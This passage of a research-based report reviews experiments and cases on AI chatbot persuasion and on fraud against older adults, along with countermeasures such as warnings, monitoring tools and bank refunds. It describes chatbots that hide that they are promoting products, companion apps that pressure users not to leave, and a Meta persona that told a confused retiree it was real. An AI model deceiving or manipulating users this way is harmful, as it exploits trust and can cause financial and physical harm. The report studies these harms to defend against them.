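*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a more demanding tutorial that takes about 15 minutes. The learner plays a language model going through its training. She first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally picks whichever of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A score changes after each choice.

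Like *Bad News*, the tutorial puts the learner in the persuader's role. She sees examples of manipulative language, produces persuasive messages about losing weight, and learns how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, and the second tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and gave priority to "Featured" hotels. No real money changed hands, but Fan and colleagues asked people to behave as if it did.

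| What the chatbot wanted | Complied after the video | Complied after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Money for no stated cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| A booking at the featured hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |

Overall, the tutorial cut the odds of complying by 42 per cent (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). This result is only just statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a 4 to a 65 per cent reduction. The numbers in each situation are too small to show where the tutorial helped most.

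People who had taken the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. But this did not explain why they resisted more, because people with higher ratings were no less likely to comply. Trust in AI did not explain it either. The tutorial also did not reliably change how well people thought they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions.

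Fan and colleagues do not know what caused the effect. People who had done the tutorial may have taken more care. In the hotel situation, they spent 9.5 minutes with the chatbot, compared with 7.0 minutes for the others. They were less likely to choose the featured hotel but more likely to say they had enough information to make an informed decision.

The tutorial also seems to have made people somewhat less willing to give to charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build resistance to all persuasion, good or bad. They see some sign of discernment because, among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. Only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, so this is weak evidence. Only about 12 of the 274 participants were 65 or older, and there was no later test.

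### Steering shoppers

The hotel situation resembles Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, in which 61.2 per cent of users chose a sponsored book when chatbots were told to promote those titles. The instruction, rather than the chat format, made the difference. When a chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 per cent of users chose a sponsored one, which was not reliably more than the 22.4 per cent on the search page. All five AI models in the experiment were about equally persuasive.

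Some chatbots also had instructions to hide that they were promoting books. They wrote less one-sided descriptions and persuaded fewer people, but 40.7 per cent of their users still chose a sponsored book, twice the share expected by chance. Only 14.6 per cent of people using these chatbots said afterwards that they had noticed any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent of those whose chatbot promoted books openly.

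People who did notice bias could usually tell which books the chatbot had favoured. With the open chatbot, about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Becoming suspicious in the first place is the difficult part, and a lesson could plausibly help by teaching shoppers to ask which product an assistant seems to favour.

The results were less promising for the group with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. Since one book in five was sponsored, the open chatbot steered people by about 41 percentage points (61.2 minus 20). With the warning and labels this fell to 35.5 points, about a seventh less. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been 37 per cent, compared with the 48 per cent that Orchinik and Rand found for political attitudes. This comparison is rough because choosing a book and shifting an opinion are different outcomes.

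The two warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand explained that an AI may emphasise one side of an issue, whereas Salvi and colleagues told people only that the chatbot would promote some products. They suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued. The labels may even have drawn attention to the wrong books, because sponsored choices were associated with caveats and flat descriptions of the rival books, which had no label. Occasionally a chatbot presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

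Shoppers may also have had little reason to resist. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. If customers are content with what they bought, it is unclear what training would protect them from.

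Participants in this experiment probably lost little by being steered towards sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues chose those books at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and all of them cost between $3 and $10. A company that pays for promotion may be selling something more expensive or less suitable. With an annuity or a hearing aid, the customer may not discover this for years. It is not known whether chatbots can steer people as easily towards expensive products. The effect of age is also unknown, because Salvi and colleagues do not report separate results for their 129 participants aged 65 or over.

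### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertisements, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps, exchanging a few messages and then saying it was leaving.

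Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so artificial companions can be made without such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure works. They asked 1,161 American adults (average age 42) to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

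| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Mentions one more thing to say first | 98 | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" reply kept people writing. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as people objected to what Jessie had said. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. 43 per cent replied politely, some even after Jessie had described grabbing their arm, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

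The "one more thing" reply held people longest and drew the fewest objections. Only 4 per cent of those who kept writing after it reacted negatively, compared with 33 per cent after the arm-grabbing reply. In a further experiment, needy or coercive replies made people feel most manipulated and most inclined to stop using the app. A company that tunes its app to keep customers for years would therefore probably drop the needy or coercive replies and keep the intriguing ones. Training that used only needy or coercive examples would then leave people unprepared for the intriguing replies.

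A rule of action looks promising here because the pressure comes at a predictable moment. The user could say goodbye and close the app without waiting for a reply. But De Freitas and colleagues did not test any training. People who feel rude leaving Jessie after 15 minutes might also find it much harder to leave a companion they have talked to every evening for a year. Guilt had no measurable effect in the experiment, but De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises in closer relationships.

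Advice to avoid such apps altogether would also have a drawback for someone like the widower in the radio group, because earlier research by De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness.

### What might carry over to engagement-optimised selling

None of these experiments trained people and then tested them against a system tuned on users' responses to keep them talking or buying. Researchers have measured parts of the problem separately. Political chatbots are more persuasive when their replies are chosen by predicted effect, a chatbot's promotion changes which book people pick, and emotional replies keep people talking longer. A general warning weakens political persuasion for at least a few minutes. Any claim about how trained people would fare against a chatbot that combined these tactics over months is inference.

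Lessons about motive seem most likely to transfer. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked against different models, topics and styles of argument, and it did not require people to spot a falsehood. Someone who remembers that an assistant may emphasise one side could apply this when buying a sofa as easily as when discussing housing policy. The results for the labelled books are the main evidence against transfer, and they suggest that people need to know how a motive shapes the advice, not only that it exists.

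The motive is also harder to describe when the chatbot has become one-sided through training, without anyone telling it to sell. An accurate lesson would have to explain how that happens, perhaps as LLMimic does, by having the learner pick the answer that earns more reward.

Customers' satisfaction with a conversation is an unreliable guide to its risks. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Tuning a system on such ratings could increase that potential while making users more satisfied.

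The case for teaching people to spot tactics is weaker. An assistant that gives a rival novel a lukewarm description uses none of the five sales tactics that Burke and colleagues taught to investors. A trainer could add lukewarm descriptions to the list, but honest booksellers give them too. The customer would have to know whether the assistant is equally frank about the books it has a reason to promote, and she can't learn that from one recommendation.

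Suppose she buys 24 books a year through the assistant, and a fifth of the books it offers are sponsored. By chance, she would buy about five sponsored books. If the assistant steers her as strongly as the chatbots that hid their aim, she buys about ten. She can't tell which five she would not otherwise have chosen, because each recommendation was reasonable and she may have enjoyed every book. This assumes that the effect of a single session continues all year, but Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could make people either more trusting or more sceptical.

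A rule could help without requiring her to detect anything. She could get ideas from the assistant and then choose from an ordinary search page, since the search page in the book experiment hardly steered people. She might have already made up her mind by then, though. Every few months, she could also look through her purchases, alone or with her daughter, to see how many the assistant had suggested and what they cost. She would then know the total, which she can't see in any single conversation, but she still wouldn't know which books were sponsored unless the company told her.

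## Reported losses, field tests and individual cases

Official statistics cover fraud but contain little about legal selling, because a customer whom a chatbot steers towards a more expensive hearing aid is unlikely to file a complaint. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts the losses of people aged 60 and over at $7.7 billion, out of $20.9 billion in total. Their losses rose by 59 per cent in a year and their complaints by 37 per cent, so the average loss per complaint also rose.

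| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Roughly 219,000 other complaints gave no age. The last row also covers several decades of life, while most of the others cover one.

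### How much of this involves AI

Across all ages, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of total losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of these complaints but suffered 39 per cent of the losses ($352 million), an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, and "distress" calls, in which someone imitates a relative in trouble, for just over $5 million.

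These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion that people lost to all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because some of those frauds may have involved no AI. Some victims may also make the opposite mistake and blame AI when a skilled human impostor fooled them. The FBI did not record AI as a category for older complainants in 2023 or 2024, so their figure can't yet be compared with earlier years.

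The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports of consumer fraud more broadly, has a much lower total for older adults. According to its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), people aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, up from about $600 million in 2020. Adjusting for the many victims who never report, the agency estimates that older adults actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the method. With a range that wide, a modest national benefit from training would be impossible to detect.

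British figures are also hard to compare. City of London Police put losses to romance fraud at more than £106 million in the 2024/25 financial year, an average of £11,222 per victim, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues update about how to prevent and respond to romance fraud* (2025). The total covers victims of all ages but only one kind of fraud.

### Why losses do not measure gullibility

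Total reported losses depend on how many people fraudsters approach, how many of those pay, how much they pay and how many victims report it. Suppose a town has 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people, and fraudsters approach 600 of the older group and 300 of the younger. Of those approached, 30 older people (5 per cent) and 24 younger people (8 per cent) lose money. Half of the older victims report it to the police, but only a quarter of the younger ones do.

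The police then receive 15 reports from older people and six from younger people. Older people appear to be two and a half times as easy to fool, although they were less likely than younger people to pay when fraudsters approached them. If each older victim loses $4,000 and each younger one $500, reported losses are $60,000 for the older group and $3,000 for the younger, and the older group looks 20 times worse by that measure.

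Reports of real fraud show a similar split between how often people lose money and how much they lose. Adults aged 18 to 59 were 34 per cent more likely than older adults to report losing money to fraud in 2021, according to FTC data summarised by PYMNTS, a business news site. The FTC's *Who experiences scams* (2022) allows for the size of each age group in its comparison. The median loss was $500 for people aged 18 to 59, $800 for people in their seventies and $1,500 for people aged 80 and over. AARP says one reason for the larger losses is that older people tend to have more to lose.

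The lower rate of reported losses among older adults continued in 2024. The FTC suggests they may be better at avoiding losses, or more inclined to report frauds that cost them nothing. In the 2021 data, older adults were 68 per cent more likely than younger adults to report spotting a fraud without losing money, which fits either explanation.

Surveys can reach fraud victims who never complained to anyone. InvestmentNews' *Americans see fraud everywhere* (2026) describes a survey of 1,218 Americans by the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners. Of respondents aged 45 and under, 32 per cent said they had lost money to fraud, compared with 20 per cent of those over 45. The younger group was also more confident of recognising digital fraud. A third of all victims had not contacted a bank, the police or any government authority, most often because they did not know whom to contact. Surveys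 still miss people who have forgotten a fraud or never discovered it, and the over-45 group here includes middle-aged people as well as older adults.

### A call from an agency that did not exist

Researchers can avoid relying on victims' memories by staging the fraud. Yu, Mottola and colleagues did this with 644 participants in a long-running study of ageing at Rush University in Chicago (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). Their average age was 85.6, and 82 had dementia. Few of the training trials included similar people.

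In late 2021, participants received letters from a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force" about a possible breach of their account. Those with a known email address also received emails, and a live agent tried to phone everyone twice. The agent said there was unusual activity on a file linked to their state pension and health insurance, and asked them to confirm their details. The researchers did not seek advance consent for the deception, and the pandemic disrupted the meetings where they had planned to explain it.

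| Response | People | Had dementia | Financial literacy (out of 100) | Scam awareness (1 to 7, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answered nor rang back | 441 (68.5%) | 14.3% | 74.7 | 2.17 |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical | 97 (15.1%) | 4.1% | 80.0 | 2.25 |
| Complied without scepticism | 106 (16.4%) | 14.2% | 72.8 | 2.55 |

The 16.4 per cent who complied would not all have lost money to a real fraudster. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who talked to the agent without suspicion as complying, even if they only confirmed that they hadn't changed their address. About 12 per cent of all participants gave away personal information, and nearly 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. But the agent applied none of the pressure that fraudsters use, and a caller who named a real agency would probably have got more people to comply.

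Most people escaped because they never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, just over half complied, as did 12 of the 17 who rang the number in the letter or email. It is unclear how many of the other 441 deliberately ignored a strange caller and how many were out or asleep.

The sceptics scored highest on average on tests of cognition, but the difference was statistically reliable only when they were compared with people who never spoke to the agent. Yu and colleagues suggest that some people with severe impairment may be unable to respond to any approach, honest or fraudulent. Most of the people who complied (91 of 106) did not have dementia. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically reliable, but those who complied still had the lowest awareness of scams.

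The researchers measured the awareness people already had and did not train anyone, so their results can't show whether raising awareness would have protected these people. A cautious woman may both read more about fraud and hang up on strangers, and her caution may protect her while the reading adds little. Early memory loss could both lower a man's awareness and make him more compliant. It would also make a lesson harder to retain, as the results for low scorers in Burke and colleagues' trial suggest. To find out whether training helps people of 85, researchers would have to train a random half of a group that age before the agent called.

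### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after leaving home to meet a woman who was actually an AI chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, drawing on interviews with his family and transcripts of his chats. Wongbandue had had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

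Wongbandue had been writing on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta, Facebook's owner. The exchange, about a thousand words long, began when he typed the letter T, apparently by mistake. The chatbot's messages quickly became flirtatious and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether she was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code. Hurrying to catch a train in the dark, Wongbandue fell, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

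This was a synthetic persona with no fraudster behind it, and nobody asked for his money. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's chatbot policies reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Those policies did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people.

Training could have taught Wongbandue to look for the signs that Billie was a chatbot. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. A person with a good memory might have learned from training what the letters meant and to trust them over the tick.

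He did become suspicious, which is what much training tries to achieve, but he put his question to the chatbot. A rule to ask somebody else would have been better in principle, but his wife and daughter both tried to talk him out of the trip, his wife hid his phone, and the police could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. An earlier lesson seems unlikely to have worked when these efforts did not.

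Training his relatives might have been more likely to help. His wife feared that someone was luring him to the city to rob him, and the family discovered the chatbot only when they opened Messenger the day after his fall. If they had known to check Messenger earlier, they could have told him that he was going to meet a chatbot, though he might have gone anyway.

### A daughter's voice and a billionaire's face

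The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes a fraud against Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old woman in Florida. She heard what seemed to be her daughter on the phone, crying and saying that she had been in a car accident and was in legal trouble. Brightwell gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her house, and realised it was a fraud only after speaking to her real daughter.

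A rule of action could have worked here, because Brightwell had time between the call and the courier's arrival to ring her daughter's usual number or ask for a family code word. But nobody can know whether she would have remembered the rule while she thought her daughter was in trouble. The committee describes the voice as an AI clone but does not explain how anyone established this.

The committee also describes Steve Beauchamp, another 82-year-old, who lost more than $690,000 of his retirement savings within several weeks. He had seen a deepfake video in which Elon Musk appeared to promote an investment. High returns and a trusted name are both among the tactics covered in Burke and colleagues' training, and Beauchamp had weeks to check the offer. Of the three cases, this is the one in which recent training would have had the best chance of helping.

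Such cases prove that an AI persona can reach an older person, and they show when someone might have interrupted it, although those moments look much clearer afterwards than they did during the call. They cannot show how often this happens, because reporters and senators tend to choose cases with severe losses. Failed attempts, such as a call in which a grandmother asks for the code word and hangs up, rarely make the news. The cases also cannot establish that training would have prevented the harm, because nobody can observe the same person with and without training.

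### Fraudsters who prepare people for the warning

*Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams* (DeLiema, 2023) reports interviews with 27 people who had experienced such scams. Fraudsters ask for gift cards because victims can buy them in ordinary shops and read out the codes over the phone. The FTC Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group notes that some interviewees had seen warning signs in the shop but paid anyway, because the fraudsters had coached them to ignore the signs. Another sign with the same message would probably not have helped these people much.

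Interviewees often had a particular reason to believe the story, such as a recent experience that matched it, or were under stress at work. Fraudsters then used strong emotional appeals that interfered with the interviewees' reasoning. When shop staff became suspicious, refusing to sell customers the cards worked better than asking them questions. Even so, the interviewees blamed themselves rather than the shops or card companies, and wanted more consumer education. The study interviewed 27 people who had all encountered the same kind of scam, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others saw a sign in time and put the cards back.

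British banks face a similar problem with romance fraud. In *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, reported that victims had hidden the real reason for a payment from their bank in 42 per cent of the cases it reviewed. The bank's question had already given these customers a warning, and by hiding the reason they helped the fraudster get past it.

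Other victims do not know that they are being defrauded. By the end of 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up had contacted more than 8,100 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, 77 per cent of them were unaware of the fraud until then, and some were preparing to sell their homes to send more money. This shows how long a fraud can continue without arousing the suspicion that most lessons depend on, although the victims were not necessarily old and the figure does not show what training they had received.

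### Where the field evidence departs from the trials

In the trials, usually no one argues against the lesson before the test. Real fraudsters can, for example by explaining in advance why a shop assistant will ask questions or why the bank's warning doesn't apply. The trained groups in the staged-call trials complied less often, but those callers had not spent weeks winning people's trust. No trial has tested whether training still works after this kind of coaching.

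Fraudsters can also exploit older adults' vigilance about their money and identity by sending them fake security alerts, as the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes. The fictitious agency in Chicago used the same approach when it asked people about unusual activity. Someone who has learned to take threats to her savings seriously may be more willing to listen to a caller who warns her of one. A lesson therefore has to cover how to respond to an alarming message, and a fair test of it should include a fake security alert.

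The trials also focus on how people judge a message once it is in front of them. Participants have to look at the email or rate the investment, whereas two thirds of the people in Chicago never spoke to the caller. Some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants already avoided unknown callers, and training people to do this might protect them more than teaching them to assess what callers say.

Finally, the trials measured effects by the number of people, while the national loss totals are in dollars. In 2025, 12,444 older Americans told the FBI they had each lost more than $100,000. They made up about 6 per cent of older complainants but together lost at least $1.2 billion. A lesson could help thousands of people refuse a small gift-card payment but barely reduce total losses if it failed to reach the few who were sending their retirement savings to someone they trusted.

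## Measures that do not rely on the user's vigilance

An older adult who trusts a scammer has no reason to recall a lesson about fraud. But a program could interrupt them, their bank could hold or refund the payment, and a social network could have refused the advertisement that led them to the scammer. Researchers have tested a few such measures in randomised trials. For most of the others, the best evidence compares figures from before and after a law changed.

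### Warnings at the moment of decision

A warning on the payment screen doesn't depend on memory, but people still have to notice it and act on it. The FTC Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group concludes that such warnings often fail. People get used to repeated warnings, and they may ignore a new one because it resembles others they have seen. They also comply less when stressed or busy, and fraudsters try to put them in that state.

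A person's friendliness can outweigh a warning. The advisory group cites a 2017 experiment in which a researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire. Some copies had a warning at the top of every page never to share personal data or bank information. People who received those copies were not significantly less likely to disclose their bank account number.

Better design makes warnings somewhat more effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in people's attention to it, and in which people disregarded a warning much less when it did not interrupt another task. In another study, people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when the warning briefly blocked the risky action.

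### Tools that monitor a chat

Warnings can also respond to what a chatbot has just written. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, in which an animated dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI model classifies a reply as manipulative. They tested it on 150 Americans aged 18 to 81, with an average age of 41. Each person planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them or claiming to have human memories. They then counted how often people followed the chatbot's suggestions.

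| Help that people received | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss made a statistically reliable difference. In the clearest example, people chose between two hotels, and the chatbot praised the one that cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw these warnings. But each group had only 30 people, and the differences between the warnings and the briefings could be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that a warning at the right moment works better than training.

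The warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but four in five never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings did not reliably change this.

AI Watchdog also gave many false alarms. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and flagged about four of the 18 ordinary replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were unnecessary. People might tolerate that in a session of 30 to 40 minutes, but someone who used the tool every day would probably start to ignore its warnings.

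Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards high-risk financial decisions. After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a label under each manipulative reply, and could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

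Participants rated how true a statement on the topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Their ratings moved 3.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting when the labels were shown, compared with 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78 per cent. Orchinik and Rand achieved a smaller reduction, 48 per cent, with a warning before the conversation, though the topics and chatbots differed.

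However, DISARM had information that a real tool would lack. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming its tactic and aim, and the labels came from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with the two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The trial therefore shows what accurate labels can do, but nobody yet knows how to produce them for a chatbot whose plans the tool can't see.

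A company that instructs its chatbot to sell knows the chatbot's aim, so a law could require the company to supply such labels. The law would be harder to apply to a chatbot that had become one-sided through tuning, because there might be no written instruction to disclose.

Every chatbot in the DISARM trial was manipulative, so it is unclear whether the labels would also put people off honest advice. The trial also provides little evidence about older adults, because only 14 of its 488 participants were 66 or older.

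### Refunds from banks

A refund can protect people who missed every warning. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into transferring money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. Before then, refunds depended on a voluntary code. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that criminals use.

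Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the rule's first year with 2023. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer. The value of these scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, and the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

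The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics attributes part of the fall to the rule because the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Firms' response to the new costs could explain this pattern, but unusually high rates also tend to fall without any intervention. The evaluation could not assess investment fraud because victims often take more than a year to report it.

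Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Between 2023 and 2025, losses through international transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Together, these increases are larger than the £73 million fall, but one cannot be subtracted from the other because the figures overlap and use different dates, and cryptocurrency fraud was already growing before the rule began.

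There is little sign so far that people take less care because they expect a refund, which is a common objection to refunding victims. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims, by value, because the customer had been too careless, although some firms told Frontier Economics that this exception is hard to use. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), also sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. It reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the rule covers. However, only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so people could become less careful as more of them learn about it.

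If the widower from the radio group sends his £900 to a British account, his bank will probably have to refund it, though it may deduct up to £100. The refund rule does not apply if he sends the money to an account abroad, where his friend says she is.

### Rules in other countries

Other governments have divided the costs differently. These were the main rules at the start of December 2026:

| Place | Who has to act | Status | An important gap |
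|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Payment firms refund customers tricked into making a transfer | In force since October 2024 | Payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Singapore | Banks or telecoms companies cover some phishing losses if they neglected set duties | In force since December 2024 | Payments that victims made themselves |
| European Union | Banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank | Awaiting a final parliamentary vote | Fraudsters posing as friends, relatives or police |
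| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms must prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Most duties expected from 31 March 2027 | Detailed codes still in draft in mid-2026 |

Singapore's framework assigns losses according to whether companies did what the rules required, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank neglected a duty, it pays. If the bank complied but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. This encourages companies to meet the listed duties but gives them less reason to look for frauds that those duties do not cover.

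According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved the European rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they are unlikely to help anyone before autumn 2028. A bank can then refuse a refund only if it has objective reasons to suspect that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The widower would get no refund under this rule, because his friend did not pose as his bank.

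Australia's Scams Prevention Framework goes furthest in extending duties beyond banks. It carries penalties of up to $50 million per breach and lets victims sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026), also a law firm, describes a proposal to compensate losses under AUD 3,000 automatically. Most of the duties have not yet taken effect, so there are no results to judge. The Australian Treasury (2025) attributes a fall in annual losses to earlier public and private efforts, including taking down thousands of scam websites, but the national total cannot show which of these efforts worked.

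### Holding a payment

Banks can also slow a payment down. Under the European rules, customers can set their own spending limits. If they raise a limit by phone or in an app, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. British banks can already hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A payment delay helps only if the victim reconsiders during it. After a call from a fake police officer, four hours may be long enough for the panic to pass or for a daughter to ring. A delay that short is much less likely to change the mind of someone who has been writing for seven weeks to a scammer they consider a friend. A victim who has already hidden the payment's real purpose from the bank may wait out the delay and still pay.

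Outsiders can contact victims while the fraud is under way, including those who suspect nothing. The FBI's Operation Level Up had saved the fraud victims it contacted an estimated $511 million by the end of 2025, or about $63,000 per person notified, according to the Senate Aging Committee. The estimate depends on how much more the victims would have sent, which nobody can observe.

### Checking who is advertising

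Many frauds start with an advertisement that earns money for the platform showing it. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents described in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud.

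Meta calls the 10 per cent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give Reuters a corrected one. The company says it fights fraud aggressively and cut user reports of scam advertisements by 58 per cent over 18 months.

Meta selects advertisements according to users' interests, so people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them. An older adult who clicks on one may therefore face more fraud than before, even if they later receive good training.

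Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspects higher prices. A high threshold protects honest businesses. If the software's estimates were accurate and Meta lowered the threshold to 80 per cent, between 5 and 20 per cent of the additional bans would hit innocent advertisers. But revenue was also a consideration. According to one document, the team that vetted advertisers in early 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Meta says this was a projection, not a hard limit.

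Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for banned fraudsters to return under a new name. Taiwan and Singapore require such checks. Meta found in tests that they immediately reduced scam advertisements there by up to 29 per cent, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). Taiwan's digital ministry reports falls of 96 per cent for investment scams and 94 per cent for impersonation. However, Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system, opened a reporting portal and threatened large fines, so the identity checks may account for only part of these falls.

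The rules seem to deter casual attempts. The Taipei Times (2025) describes a reporter who tried to buy scam advertisements as a test and could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore. But Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries. A fall in scam advertisements in Taiwan therefore overstates the worldwide benefit, and some of the harm may have moved to countries without such checks.

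Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. The company told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures. In Britain, payment firms pay for refunds even when a fraud began on a social network. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

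### Rules for AI models

Developers can try to stop their models from manipulating people, whether or not they are on guard. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour that forbid manipulating users. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it monitors in its models.

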